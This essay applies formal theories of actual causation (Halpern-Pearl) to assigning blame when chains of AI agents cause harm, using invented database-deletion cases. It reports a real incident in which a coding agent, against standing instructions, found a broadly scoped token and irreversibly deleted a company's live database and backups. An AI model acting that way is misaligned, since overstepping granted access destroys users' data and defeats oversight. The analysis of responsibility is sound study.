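# Assigning responsibility for harmful outcomes in multi-step AI agent pipelines

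## What is being asked when a chain of AI agents causes harm?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, reading the situation, choosing an action, receiving the result and then choosing the next action. It acts through tools, which are ordinary software, such as a web search or a database command, that the model calls by writing a request. Companies increasingly combine several agents, so that one plans, another carries out the plan and a third checks the work. When these agents delete the wrong data or pay the wrong supplier, many steps may lie between the person's instruction and the damage, and somebody has to work out which steps caused the harm and how much each contributed. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have long studied what makes one event the cause of another in a particular case, and researchers have recently begun to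 apply these theories to agents. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), for example, treats an agent's run as a causal model and resamples individual steps to measure how much the probability of failure changes.

A pipeline is a chain of human instructions, agents and tool calls in which later steps act on the output of earlier ones. Often an orchestrating agent splits up the job and assigns the parts to subagents. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code describes a subagent as an assistant with its own instructions, tools, permissions and context window (the text available to the model at one time). The subagent works in that window and returns only a summary. This keeps the main conversation short, but it can also leave every agent without some of the information that others acted on. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes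 how a small local error, such as an invented fact or a wrong tool call, can pass through round after round until the origin of the resulting failure is no longer apparent.

Investigators work from the trace, the record of one run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for locating the source of failures, represents each step as an input, an output and the component that acted, with identifiers for the step and the agent. Commercial tools record similar information. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Integrations and observability*, a default trace includes model calls, tool calls and their outputs, handoffs between agents, and guardrails (automatic checks on what agents take in and put out). A complete trace shows what happened and in what order, but a log of a single run can't show whether the harm would still have occurred if one step had gone differently.

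### Cause, blame and liability

Asking who is responsible for a harm can mean asking what caused it, for example whether lost data would have survived if the reviewing agent had rejected the plan. The answer depends on how the pipeline works, not on whether the reviewer was careless, deceived or diligent. The question can also be about blame, which depends on what each participant was supposed to do and what it could have known at the time. Or it can be about legal liability, meaning who has to pay or answer in court. The law holds people and companies liable, so even a correct finding that a subagent caused a loss does not settle whether its developer, the company that deployed it or the maker of a tool is liable.

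Whether an agent caused a harm is a separate question from whether it breached a duty. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents an auditing system for teams of AI agents and robots whose verdicts follow the four elements of negligence law: duty (what a participant was obliged to do), breach (whether it failed to do it), causation and harm. An agent can breach a duty without affecting the outcome, or can be a cause without any breach, as when it accurately passes on a bad command it received. Audita flags the second kind of agent as a "conduit". When Du and Chen held the causal facts of their incidents fixed and varied only the standard of duty, the finding of culpability reversed in 69.8% of the incidents.

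Du and Chen also argue that causing harm does not by itself make an agent blameworthy. Suppose a malicious agent issues a harmful command whenever a certain innocent agent has sent it a message, and behaves well otherwise. The innocent agent's message is a cause of the harm, because the harm would not have happened without it. If causing harm were enough for blame, the attacker could frame anyone it liked. Investigators still need to identify the causes correctly, because negligence requires causation as well as breach, and a mistake about the causes will lead to a mistake about liability. Du and Chen therefore offer their verdicts as an input to insurers, regulators and courts, and leave them to apportion liability.

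### The deleted customer table

In a hypothetical case, a manager tells an orchestrating agent to delete the unused tables in a company's database and names no exclusions. A lookup tool that checks which tables are still in use wrongly reports the customer table as unused. A planner subagent puts that table on the deletion list. A reviewer subagent approves the list, an executor subagent issues the delete call, and the customer records are lost.

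The standard way to reason about such a story is to turn it into a structural model, a set of variables with equations that describe how each depends on the others. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, sets out the version that most later work relies on. It deals with actual causation, the causing of one particular event, rather than with general statements such as "smoking causes lung cancer." Even if lookup tools often make mistakes, this tool's mistake may not have caused this loss.

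Six variables are enough for the story. Each takes the value 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not.

- I: the manager's instruction names no exclusions.
- L: the lookup tool reports the customer table as unused.
- P: the planner lists the customer table for deletion. P = I and L.
- V: the reviewer passes the list.
- D: the executor issues the delete call for the customer table. D = P and V.
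- H: the customer records are lost. H = D.

Halpern calls these endogenous variables, meaning that the model contains an equation for each. The model also has exogenous variables, whose values come from outside it. Here they are whatever led the manager to phrase the instruction that way, whatever was wrong with the lookup tool, and whatever made the reviewer let the list through. The equations for I, L and V just copy these outside factors. The model includes I, L and V because only an endogenous variable can be a candidate cause in Halpern's framework, so a modeller who wants to ask about the manager's instruction has to give it its own variable.

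A context is one setting of all the exogenous variables. In the story's context, I, L and V are all 1. The other values follow by working down the list: P is 1, so D is 1, so H is 1. This always gives exactly one solution if the model has no feedback, meaning that the variables can be ordered so that none depends on a later one. Here, the order of steps in a run is one such order.

Each equation is also a claim about what would happen in circumstances that never arose. "D = P and V" means that the executor deletes any listed table once the reviewer has passed the list, and would not have deleted the customer table if the reviewer had rejected the list. The trace shows only the case in which P and V were both 1. Investigators have to work out the other cases from knowledge of the software or by experiment. Language-model agents may act differently on the same input, so a strict equation is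 an idealisation of their behaviour.

An intervention on the model shows what would have happened if a variable had taken a different value. The modeller replaces the variable's equation with the chosen value and solves the rest as before. To set the planner's variable P to 0, for example, the modeller replaces "P = I and L" with "P = 0". D and H then become 0, while I and L stay at 1 because neither depends on P. By contrast, someone who merely learned that P was 0, by finding the customer table missing from the list, would conclude that the instruction or the lookup must have been different. An intervention blocks that inference, so it can test the planner's step separately from everything that led up to it.

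### The but-for test

Lawyers have long tested causation by asking whether the harm would have occurred but for a given event. In Halpern's terms, an event X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both actually happened and intervening to set X to at least one other value would have prevented the outcome. Testing each step of the story takes five interventions.

| Intervention | I | L | P | V | D | H |
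|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the actual run) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set I to 0: the manager excludes the customer table | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set L to 0: the tool reports the table as in use | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set P to 0: the planner leaves the table off the list | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set V to 0: the reviewer rejects the list | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set D to 0: the executor does not issue the call | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

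If the instruction, the false report, the listing, the approval or the delete call had been absent, the records would have survived. All five are therefore but-for causes of the loss, and the test can't distinguish between them because it gives only a yes or no answer, which is yes for each.

Substituting the equations into one another shows why. Since H = D, D = P and V, and P = I and L, the loss is given by H = I and L and V. The three outside factors allow eight contexts, and the records are lost only in the one where all three go wrong. Halpern gives a simpler example with the same structure, in which a forest burns only if lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, so each is a but-for cause of the fire.

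A more refined definition of causation will not shorten the list, at least in this case. Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 and an updated one in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. Halpern proves that a but-for cause of an outcome is a cause of it under all three. The refined definitions also capture causes that the but-for test misses, for instance when two events would each have been enough to cause the harm, or when one event prevented the other from causing it. Neither happens in the deletion story as told so far.

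The number of causes also depends on which variables the modeller includes. The six variables leave out the orchestrating agent, on the assumption that it passed on the manager's instruction unchanged. Adding a variable O for this agent, with O = I and P = (O and L), makes it a sixth but-for cause, although the events are the same. The modeller could also add earlier events, such as the purchase of the lookup tool or the decision to give agents access to the database. The number of causes is therefore a poor guide to how much any one of them mattered.

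All five answers are still true, and each identifies a point where the company could have prevented the loss. But a company that wants to know whom to hold accountable has learned only that everyone was involved, and at this point people tend to look for a shortcut.

### Blaming the step that did the damage

The most obvious shortcut is to blame whatever carried out the harmful act, but this ignores everything upstream. In the story, the rule picks out the executor, which came last in the chain and whose delete call destroyed the records. It would give the same answer if the reviewer had been bribed, or if there had been no reviewer. Under the but-for test, however, the executor has the same standing as the other four. It may also have been the worst placed of the five to notice a problem. If it worked in its own context window, as subagents commonly do, it may have received only an approved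 list, without seeing the manager's wording or the lookup.

A case from April 2026 shows how hard the rule can be even to apply. PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database and its volume-level backups to a single command. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment (a separate copy for testing). It hit an obstacle and tried to clear it by deleting a storage volume hosted by Railway, the company's cloud provider. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's own account, in which nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The agent found an access token on the user's machine with the broadest permissions that Railway issues.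 Railway's programming interface accepted the request because it was properly authenticated, and ran the deletion at once. The same deletion made through Railway's web dashboard could have been undone for 48 hours.

Railway's software erased the volume on an order from the agent, which would not have given the order if it had stopped to ask. With the 48-hour delay in place, the deletion could have been reversed, and a token limited to the test environment would presumably not have reached the live data. On these accounts, the deletion had several but-for causes, and they belong to different parties. When PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent for an explanation, it admitted that it had guessed instead of checking. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Crane still put more blame on the surrounding systems, above all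 on an interface that let one unconfirmed call wipe a volume and the backups stored on it. Computing reports that other users blamed PocketOS for trusting an agent with critical work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface; the outlet had seen no comparable response from Cursor or Anthropic.

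There is some reason to examine the agent closely in this case, because it chose the deletion itself, against standing instructions, while the executor in the invented story carried out an approved list. That reason depends on what the agent had been told and what it could have checked, not on its place in the chain.

The shortcut does worst when the decisive failure is an omission. Du and Chen simulated accidents in which a machine strikes a worker during maintenance because no one sent the required order to halt. Every recorded command complied with the rules. In all 74 held-out test incidents, a method that tests one recorded step at a time blamed the only participant that had acted, which was innocent.

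### Looking for the one culprit

A harmful outcome need not have a single culprit, though much of the research on failures in agent pipelines assumes that it does and tries to find it. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) calls a step a decisive error if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, which is close to the but-for test. It grants that one run may contain several decisive errors, but names the earliest as the root cause. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* looks instead for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier meant to catch such errors lets it through two steps later, the benchmark assigns the failure to the verifier, because the run could still have been saved until then.

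Both rules are reasonable, but they give different answers in the deletion story. Leaving the manager aside, the lookup is the earliest step whose correction would have saved the records. The reviewer's approval is the point of no return, given that the executor always acts on approved lists. The facts of the case are the same under both rules, which differ only in which of several true causes should get the label.

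Joint causation may also be the usual case. Du and Chen planted faults in a pipeline that worked on school mathematics problems. It had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers and had a stated duty to stop certain errors, and a verifier. They had expected joint causation to be rare, but a solver and the aggregator were joint causes in 56 of 57 failures, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41 in three separately generated sets of runs. Much of this follows from the design, because an aggregator with such a duty becomes a but-for cause of almost every one of those errors it fails to stop. The figures therefore don't give a rate for pipelines in general, but pipelines with a checking step, like the one in the deletion story, are common.

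For a programmer who wants the next run to succeed, naming any one of the five causes may be enough, and the natural choice is the one that is easiest to fix. But a single cause leaves out too much to be an account of responsibility. If a company traced its loss to the lookup tool, fixed the tool and stopped investigating, it would still be running a reviewer that had approved a list with the customer table on it.

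## What makes a step an actual cause when others would have done the same damage?

By the but-for test, the deletion story had five causes, which is too many. With a small change to the story, the test gives too few. Suppose the orchestrating agent sends the approved list to two executors, and both delete the customer table at the same moment. D1 is the call from executor 1, and D2 is the call from executor 2. Each executor acts if the planner listed the table (P) and the reviewer passed the list (V), so D1 = D2 = P and V, and the loss is H = D1 or D2.

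If executor 1 had not acted, executor 2 would have destroyed the records anyway, and vice versa. So neither call is a but-for cause, even though these two calls wiped the data. The instruction, the false report, the listing and the approval are still but-for causes, because both calls needed each of them. If different companies ran the two executors, each could correctly say that its own agent had made no difference to the outcome.

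Philosophers call this overdetermination, where two or more events were each enough to produce the outcome and each took effect. In the related case of preemption, one event produces the outcome and so stops another that would have produced it. Halpern and Pearl's definitions deal with both cases by asking the but-for question under altered circumstances. If executor 2 had not issued a call, the records would have survived without executor 1's call, and that counts towards calling executor 1 a cause.

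The hard part is deciding which alterations to allow. Halpern and Pearl, in the 2005 version of *Causes and Explanations*, repeat the philosopher Stephen Yablo's warning that if investigators can hold any fact fixed, they can make any event appear to be a cause of any other. For example, an investigator could hold fixed the fact that the company lost its records if and only if the office lights were on. Both things happened, so the "if and only if" is true, and holding it fixed makes the loss depend on the lights. Halpern and Pearl prevent this by allowing only alterations that set variables in the model to particular values, and by limiting which settings an investigator may use.

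### The definition, clause by clause

The definition applies to a structural model M in a context u. The expression (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true when M's equations are solved in that context, and [Y ← y] φ means that φ would be true if an intervention set Y to y. The sign ¬ means "not". A candidate cause X = x, where X may be one variable or several, is an actual cause of the outcome φ if three conditions hold.

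- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The candidate and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: the outcome depends on the candidate, in a sense that differs between the three versions of the definition.
- AC3: X is minimal. No smaller part of X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 removes padding. Without it, as Halpern remarks, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then so does dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

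For AC2, Halpern and Pearl, in the 2001 version of *Causes and Explanations*, divide the endogenous variables into two groups. Z contains the candidate and is meant to cover the path from it to the outcome. W, the witness set, contains the variables off to the side, which the investigator fixes during the test. The original AC2 requires some such division, and some values x′ and w′, for which two things are true:

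- AC2(a): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ.
- AC2(b): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w′, Z′ ← z] φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z stands for the actual values.

Part (a) is the but-for test in altered circumstances. With W set to w′, changing the candidate must prevent the outcome. Part (b) checks that setting W to w′ has not changed the process that actually produced the outcome. With W still at w′ and the candidate back at its actual value, the outcome must occur whether or not the investigator also restores any of the variables on the path to their actual values.

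In 2003, Hopkins and Pearl published a counterexample to Halpern and Pearl's original definition of actual cause. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, C does, and the prisoner dies. The definition counts A's loading as a cause of the death, even though nobody fired that gun. The pipeline equivalent would be an agent that writes a deletion script for a maintenance agent, which never runs it, while an executor deletes the table by other means.

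Now take B and C as the witness set, and suppose that B shoots and C does not. In those circumstances the prisoner dies if A loads the gun and lives if A does not, so parts (a) and (b) both hold. Under the original definition, A's loading is a cause of the death. The 2005 update closes this gap by making part (b) stricter:

- Updated AC2(b): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w′, Z′ ← z] φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z.

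The investigator must now also try altering only some of the witness set. If C does not shoot and B behaves as he really did, nobody shoots and the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so the loading fails the test. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) describes a different repair, which keeps the original definition and adds a variable to the model for "A loaded B's gun and B fired it". That variable was actually 0 because B did not fire, and restoring it to 0 under part (b) prevents A's loading from counting as a cause. Halpern shows that adding suitable variables can always make the original definition usable.

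The modified definition of 2015 goes further and forbids invented circumstances altogether. It replaces the whole of AC2 with one condition:

- Modified AC2(a): for some set W of variables, whose actual values are w, and some value x′, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.

An investigator may freeze variables at their actual values but may not change them. B never fired, so the investigator may not suppose that he did, and A's loading is not a cause. Part (b) becomes unnecessary, because freezing variables at their actual values while the candidate also keeps its actual value reproduces what happened, including the outcome. This is convenient for work on traces, since every frozen value comes from the run and the investigator has to invent only the candidate's values.

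Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that this or any other definition is the right one, and thinks the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. Researchers are still proposing alternatives, and *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) alone puts forward twelve. Each definition can be checked against cases where people have firm views about the answer.

### Two executors at once

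AC1 holds for the two simultaneous deletions because both calls and the loss happened. Under the original definition, D2 can be the witness set, with its value set to 0. The records then survive if D1 is 0 and disappear if D1 is 1, whatever else the investigator restores. So D1 = 1 is a cause of the loss, and by the same argument so is D2 = 1. The updated definition also requires the records to disappear when D1 is 1 and executor 2 acts as it really did, and they do. Each executor is therefore a cause under both of the older definitions.

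Under the modified definition, we cannot suppose that executor 2 held back, because it actually acted. With D2 at 1, the loss occurs whatever executor 1 does, so D1 = 1 is not a cause by itself. Neither is D2 = 1, for the same reason. But a candidate cause can consist of several events. Changing both D1 and D2 saves the records, while changing only one does not, so the pair satisfies AC3. The cause is therefore "D1 = 1 and D2 = 1", and Halpern calls each of the two events part of a cause.

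Either call alone would have been enough to cause the loss. The two belong together because preventing the loss would have meant stopping both.

In the standard forest fire example described earlier, the fire needed both the lightning and the arsonist's match. If either is enough, the equation becomes "lightning or match", and the verdicts are the same as for the two executors. The older definitions count the lightning and the match as causes in both versions. Under the modified definition, they are separate causes when the fire needs both, but form a single joint cause when either suffices. An investigator who finds that an event was only part of a cause therefore knows that removing it alone would not have prevented the outcome. Halpern grants that calling each event a cause outright could also be seen as an advantage of the older definitions.

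It is hard to say who is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reports that David Lewis thought symmetrical overdetermination a poor test for any theory, because people have no clear judgements about it. The disagreement matters less to the two companies than it might seem, because under all three definitions neither can cite the other's executor to show that its own played no part in causing the harm.

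Supposing executor 2 idle can change more than D2, but part (b) requires only that the outcome stay the same despite such changes. For example, if the database counts delete requests and drops the table once the count reaches one, idling executor 2 lowers the count from two to one, and the table is still dropped. Halpern and Pearl discuss a vote with this structure, in which two people vote for a measure that needs only one vote and a machine adds up the total. If every variable along the path had to keep its actual value, neither vote would be a cause on its own, merely because the model included the total.

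### The call that found nothing to delete

Exactly simultaneous deletions are probably rare. More often one call removes the table before the other arrives. To describe this, the model needs two more variables. T1 is 1 if executor 1's call removes the table, and T2 is 1 if executor 2's call does. When executor 1's call arrives first, the equations are T1 = D1, T2 = D2 and not T1, and H = T1 or T2. In the actual run, both executors issue their calls, so T1 is 1 and T2 is 0.

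This is called late preemption because one process is almost complete when the other stops it. Most people would say that executor 1 caused the loss and executor 2 did not. The but-for test again identifies neither as a cause, but holding T2 at its actual value distinguishes them.

| Intervention | D1 | T1 | D2 | T2 | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the actual run) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set D1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
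| Set D1 to 0, hold T2 at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set D2 to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set D2 to 0, hold T2 at 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With T2 frozen at 0, the loss depends on executor 1's call, so D1 = 1 is a cause under the modified definition. No similar freeze makes the loss depend on executor 2's call. The other variables an investigator might freeze, D1 and T1, were both 1, and holding them there only makes the loss more certain.

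The older definitions need a longer argument, because they let an investigator suppose that executor 1 did not issue its call. The records are then lost only if executor 2 issues its call, which satisfies part (a). But T2 lies on the path from D2 to the loss, so part (b) requires the investigator to also try restoring T2 to 0. Part (b) fails because the records then survive even though executor 2 issued its call. Every other witness set fails too. D2 can affect the loss only through T2, so the witness set cannot include T2. Part (a) requires T1 to be 0, and the records survive whenever T1 and T2 are both 0, so restoring T2 to 0 makes part (b) fail again.

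In the best-known version of this case, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so if hers had not. In the usual model, Suzy's rock hits if she throws, Billy's hits if he throws and hers does not hit, and the bottle shatters if either rock hits. The two executors have the same equations, with Suzy as executor 1. All three definitions count Suzy's throw, but not Billy's, as a cause of the shattering.

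Freezing T2 at 0 does create an odd situation, in which the table is still there, a valid delete call arrives, and nothing happens. Halpern defends the move by appealing to how people argue: anyone who blames Suzy and not Billy points out that her rock hit the bottle and his did not. Halpern and Pearl give an example that sounds less odd. Fire A burns down a house shortly before fire B would have reached it, and many juries would treat fire A as the cause. The loss of the house does depend on fire A if we suppose that firefighters arrive between the two fires. For the database, we could suppose that an administrator revokes executor 2's access between the two calls, an ordinary enough event that stops executor 2 from deleting the table without changing anything executor 1 did.

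Executor 1's call counts as a cause whether or not it made the harm happen sooner. Suppose the company misses an invoicing deadline a week later because its records are gone. Executor 1's call is a cause of that too, even though the company would have missed the deadline at the same time if executor 2 had deleted the records instead.

### When nobody recorded which call took effect

Without T1 and T2, the model has the same equation as simultaneous deletion, H = D1 or D2, and the same variables and values. It therefore can't distinguish a call that destroyed the records from one that had nothing to destroy. Executor 2, which was not a cause in the fuller model, becomes a cause under the older definitions and part of a cause under the modified one. Under the modified definition, executor 1 also drops from being a cause by itself to being part of one.

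Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, give the general rule that to argue that one event preempted another, the model must contain a variable whose value depends on which of them was the actual cause. They compare this with evidence in court. A lawyer might show which of two people fired the fatal shot by proving that the bullet entered from the left, when the other person's bullet would have entered from the right.

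In a pipeline, the obvious evidence is the database's response to each call. If the trace shows that one call dropped the table and the other returned an error because no such table existed, the investigator has good grounds for including T1 and T2. But some delete commands report success whether or not the table existed, and an executor that returns only a summary may omit the response. The trace would then contain two apparently successful deletions, and the investigator could not tell preemption from overdetermination.

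Reliable timestamps can show which call deleted the table. Halpern and Pearl consider the complaint that adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle builds the answer into the model. They concede that one shortcut, an outcome variable that records whose rock shattered the bottle, "borders on cheating". But they also give a model that needs no such labels, only general rules that apply at every moment. For the database, the rules would be that a delete call works if the table still exists when the call arrives, and that a deleted table stays deleted. If executor 1's call arrives before executor 2's, these rules again make executor 1's call the cause. An investigator therefore needs to know only the order of the calls and how the database behaves, provided the clocks can be trusted.

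The modeller's choice of variables can also change which agents count as causes. Suppose the two deletions really were simultaneous, and someone adds a variable for "executor 2 removed the table alone" but no counterpart for executor 1. The variable is truly 0, but the equations now have the same form as in the rock-throwing case, and executor 2 is not even part of a cause under any of the definitions. Halpern shows the same thing with the lightning and the match. If the modeller instead adds variables for each event acting alone and for both acting together, each event becomes a cause by itself, even under the modified definition. He regards this as a strength because the choice of variables shows which features of the event the modeller cares about. In a dispute between two companies, though, it would let one of them clear its own agent without misstating any facts.

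Halpern and Pearl reply to this kind of worry that the argument should be about which model represents the situation better. Halpern and Hitchcock add that the choice of model has limits. Once someone has chosen the variables, experiments can in principle test the equations, and the choice of variables needs a justification that an opponent can challenge. A one-sided variable would be hard to justify if the database had treated both calls alike. Still, adding detail may not settle the verdict. Halpern proved in 2014 that adding variables can switch it between yes and no endlessly, even if every existing relation in the model stays intact. It can't switch endlessly if the model also ranks situations by how normal they are.

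### A fallback agent that never had to act

A pipeline may also keep a second executor on standby, to act only if the first one fails. Let F be 1 if this fallback agent is ready. Leaving aside the planner and the reviewer, D2 = F and not D1, and H = D1 or D2. In the actual run, the fallback is ready but does nothing because executor 1 deletes the table, so D2 is 0.

This is early preemption, in which the rival process stops before it has properly begun. Executor 1's call is not a cause under the but-for test, because the fallback would have stepped in. But if the investigator freezes D2 at 0 and sets D1 to 0, the records survive, so the call is a cause under the modified definition. It is also a cause under the two older definitions, because they too allow variables to be frozen at their actual values. The fallback's readiness is not a cause under any of the three definitions. The equations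 have the same form as for the late call, but the evidence is easier to get. A complete trace contains no delete call from the fallback, so the investigator doesn't need to know how the database responded to one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a matching case. Two assassins, A and B, take aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him, and B, seeing A pull the trigger, doesn't fire. In 1973, Lewis proposed handling such cases with chains of dependence. By the time A's bullet is in the air, B has given up, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on A having taken aim. This chain from A's action to the death makes A's action a cause, and no such chain leads from B's action.

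Whether Lewis's chain of dependence works for a fallback agent depends on what the agent is waiting for. If it stands down as soon as executor 1 sends its call, nothing else would delete the table while the call is on its way, so the chain links the call to the deletion. If it waits to see whether the table is gone, the chain breaks, because the fallback would step in if the call were interrupted at any point. The chain breaks for a similar reason in the rock-throwing case, where Billy's rock is still on its way when the bottle shatters. Holding the fallback inactive, as it actually was, gives the right answer in both designs.

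The company can't tell what to fix just from knowing which step caused the damage. Executor 1 destroyed the records, but switching it off would not have saved them, because the fallback would have used the same approved list.

### How the three definitions relate

Halpern proves that the modified definition is at least as strict as the original and updated definitions. If X = x is part of a cause of an outcome under the modified definition, then X = x by itself is a cause of that outcome under the other two.

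The example of the simultaneous executors shows why. The two calls form a joint cause under the modified definition, and we need to show that D1 = 1 alone is a cause under the older definitions. Those definitions allow the investigator to put D2 in the witness set and suppose it is 0. Changing D1 as well then saves the records, which satisfies part (a). If part (b) failed, then with D1 at its actual value, changing D2 and perhaps freezing some other variables would be enough to save the records. But then D2 = 1 would satisfy the modified condition without D1, so the pair would not be minimal, which contradicts AC3. The general proof follows the same steps for joint causes of any size.

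If an investigator finds that a step was a cause under the modified definition, anyone who accepts one of the older definitions has to accept that finding too. The investigator can also use the theorem in reverse to clear steps. Executor 2's late call is not a cause under the original definition, so it cannot be even part of a cause under the modified one, and the investigator does not need to search through every possible combination of events.

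The converse of the theorem is false. A's loading of the unfired gun is a cause under the original definition only. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) uses a poisoning to show that the updated and modified definitions also give different results. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose and Julie gives him a whole one, although Julie could have given less. Jane is a cause of his death under the older definitions but not even part of a cause under the modified one. Dyrkolbotn considers the modified definition's result a mistake because Jane's poison contributed to killing Bob.

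## Which counterexamples remain, and how do they arise in agent pipelines?

The half-dose poisoning is one of many stories in which a definition of actual cause gives an answer that some or most people reject. Halpern tests all three of his definitions on a series of these stories. Several involve features common in agent pipelines, such as safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary and votes among agents. The pipeline versions below are invented.

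### A filter with nothing to remove

The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock adapted a case called bogus prevention from one by Hiddleston. An assassin changes his mind and does not poison his victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway, and the victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive.

Suppose a filter strips hidden instructions out of documents before an agent reads them. It processes a document that contains none, and the company's records are intact when the run ends. Let C be 1 if the document is clean, F be 1 if the filter runs, and S be 1 if the records survive. An unfiltered hidden instruction would have made the agent delete the records, so S = C or F.

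The original and updated definitions make the filter a cause of the records' survival, because they let an investigator suppose that the document was not clean. Under the modified definition, the filter is not a cause by itself, but it is part of a joint cause with the clean document. The filter's vendor could therefore claim that it prevented a disaster in this run, even though the document was clean.

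The equation has the same form, H = D1 or D2, as the one for two executors that delete a table at the same moment, and the variables have the same values. In the two-executor case, it seems reasonable to count both calls as causes. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, call this the problem of isomorphism. Two stories can have identical equations but require different verdicts, so a definition that depends only on the equations will get one of them wrong.

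One remedy is to add a variable for the mechanism, or how the outcome came about. Let N be 1 if the filter removes a hidden instruction. Then N = F and not C, and S = C or N. In the actual run N was 0, so the filter fails part (b) of the older definitions for the same reason as executor 2's late call. Under the modified definition, the filter is not even part of a cause. Anyone with a complete trace can easily determine N by comparing the document before and after filtering.

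### Ranking situations by how normal they are

Halpern and Hitchcock's own remedy keeps the same variables but limits what an investigator may suppose. It ranks worlds by normality, where a world is a complete assignment of values to the endogenous variables. The expression s ≽ s′ means that world s is at least as normal as world s′. Some pairs of worlds may be incomparable.

The witness world is the one that an investigator describes to satisfy AC2(a), with X changed to x′ and W set to w. The extra condition is that it must be at least as normal as the actual one:

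s(X = x′, W = w, u) ≽ s(u)

The condition reflects an observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller that when people imagine how things might have gone differently, they tend to change what was exceptional rather than what was routine.

In the coffee story, people typically put neither poison nor antidote in a drink. The actual world contains the antidote and no poison, while the witness world contains poison and no antidote. Neither world is at least as normal as the other, so the antidote is not a cause. The filter is even more clearly not a cause if it runs on every document and hidden instructions are rare, because the witness world then has two unusual features, a missing filter and a hidden instruction.

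But suppose the agent reads mostly hostile documents and the filter seldom runs. A hostile document with no filter is then more normal than what actually happened, so the filter counts as a cause of the records' survival even though it removed nothing. The variable N gives the right answer in both settings. Halpern also suggests that adding such a variable is the better solution for the coffee story.

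The ranking is more useful for the deletion story, in which the but-for test could not distinguish between five causes. Suppose managers seldom list exclusions and the lookup tool is seldom wrong. The false report is still a cause because undoing it makes the world more normal, but the manager's instruction no longer counts as one, since adding the missing exclusion would make the world less normal.

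Whether the reviewer's approval counts as a cause depends on what "normal" means. Halpern and Hitchcock allow it to cover what usually happens as well as what morality, law, company policy or proper functioning requires. If this reviewer passes almost everything, a rejection would be statistically abnormal, so the approval is not a cause. If the reviewer was supposed to reject lists containing live tables, a rejection would have been more normal, so the approval is a cause. On the statistical reading, a reviewer could avoid being counted as a cause by being lax every time. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a similar worry about a neighbour who promises to water some flowers but is known to be unreliable. They suspect people would blame the neighbour no less but might see the neglect as less of a cause.

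Experiments provide evidence that norms affect such judgements. In a study by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving the receptionist with none to write down an important message. Only the assistant is allowed to take pens. On a scale from −3 to +3, people gave an average of 2.2 to the statement that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the same statement about the assistant. When other researchers repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7, the averages were 4.05 and 2.51. In a version where both were allowed to take pens, the professor's average fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the assistant had done nothing different. These results are evidence of how people talk about causes, but they don't establish that an investigator should do the same.

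### A router whose choice made no difference

In an example by the philosopher Ned Hall, an engineer flips a switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives as it would have anyway. The usual view is that flipping the switch did not cause the arrival.

In the pipeline version, suppose a router hands the approved deletion list to subagent 1, but subagent 2 would also have deleted the customer table if it had received the list. Let R be 1 if the router picks subagent 1. Whether R = 1 is a cause of the loss depends on which other variables the modeller includes, as Halpern shows for the train example.

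| Variables added to the model | Original and updated | Modified | With a normality ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subagent received the list | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Whether each subagent had permission to delete | Cause | Part of a cause | Not a cause |
| Whether each subagent issued a delete call | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |

If the model includes permissions, the older definitions let an investigator suppose that subagent 2 had none, in which case the loss depends on the router. Under the modified definition, the investigator can't suppose this while testing the router alone. But changing both the router's choice and subagent 2's permission would have saved the records, while changing only one would not, so the two form a joint cause.

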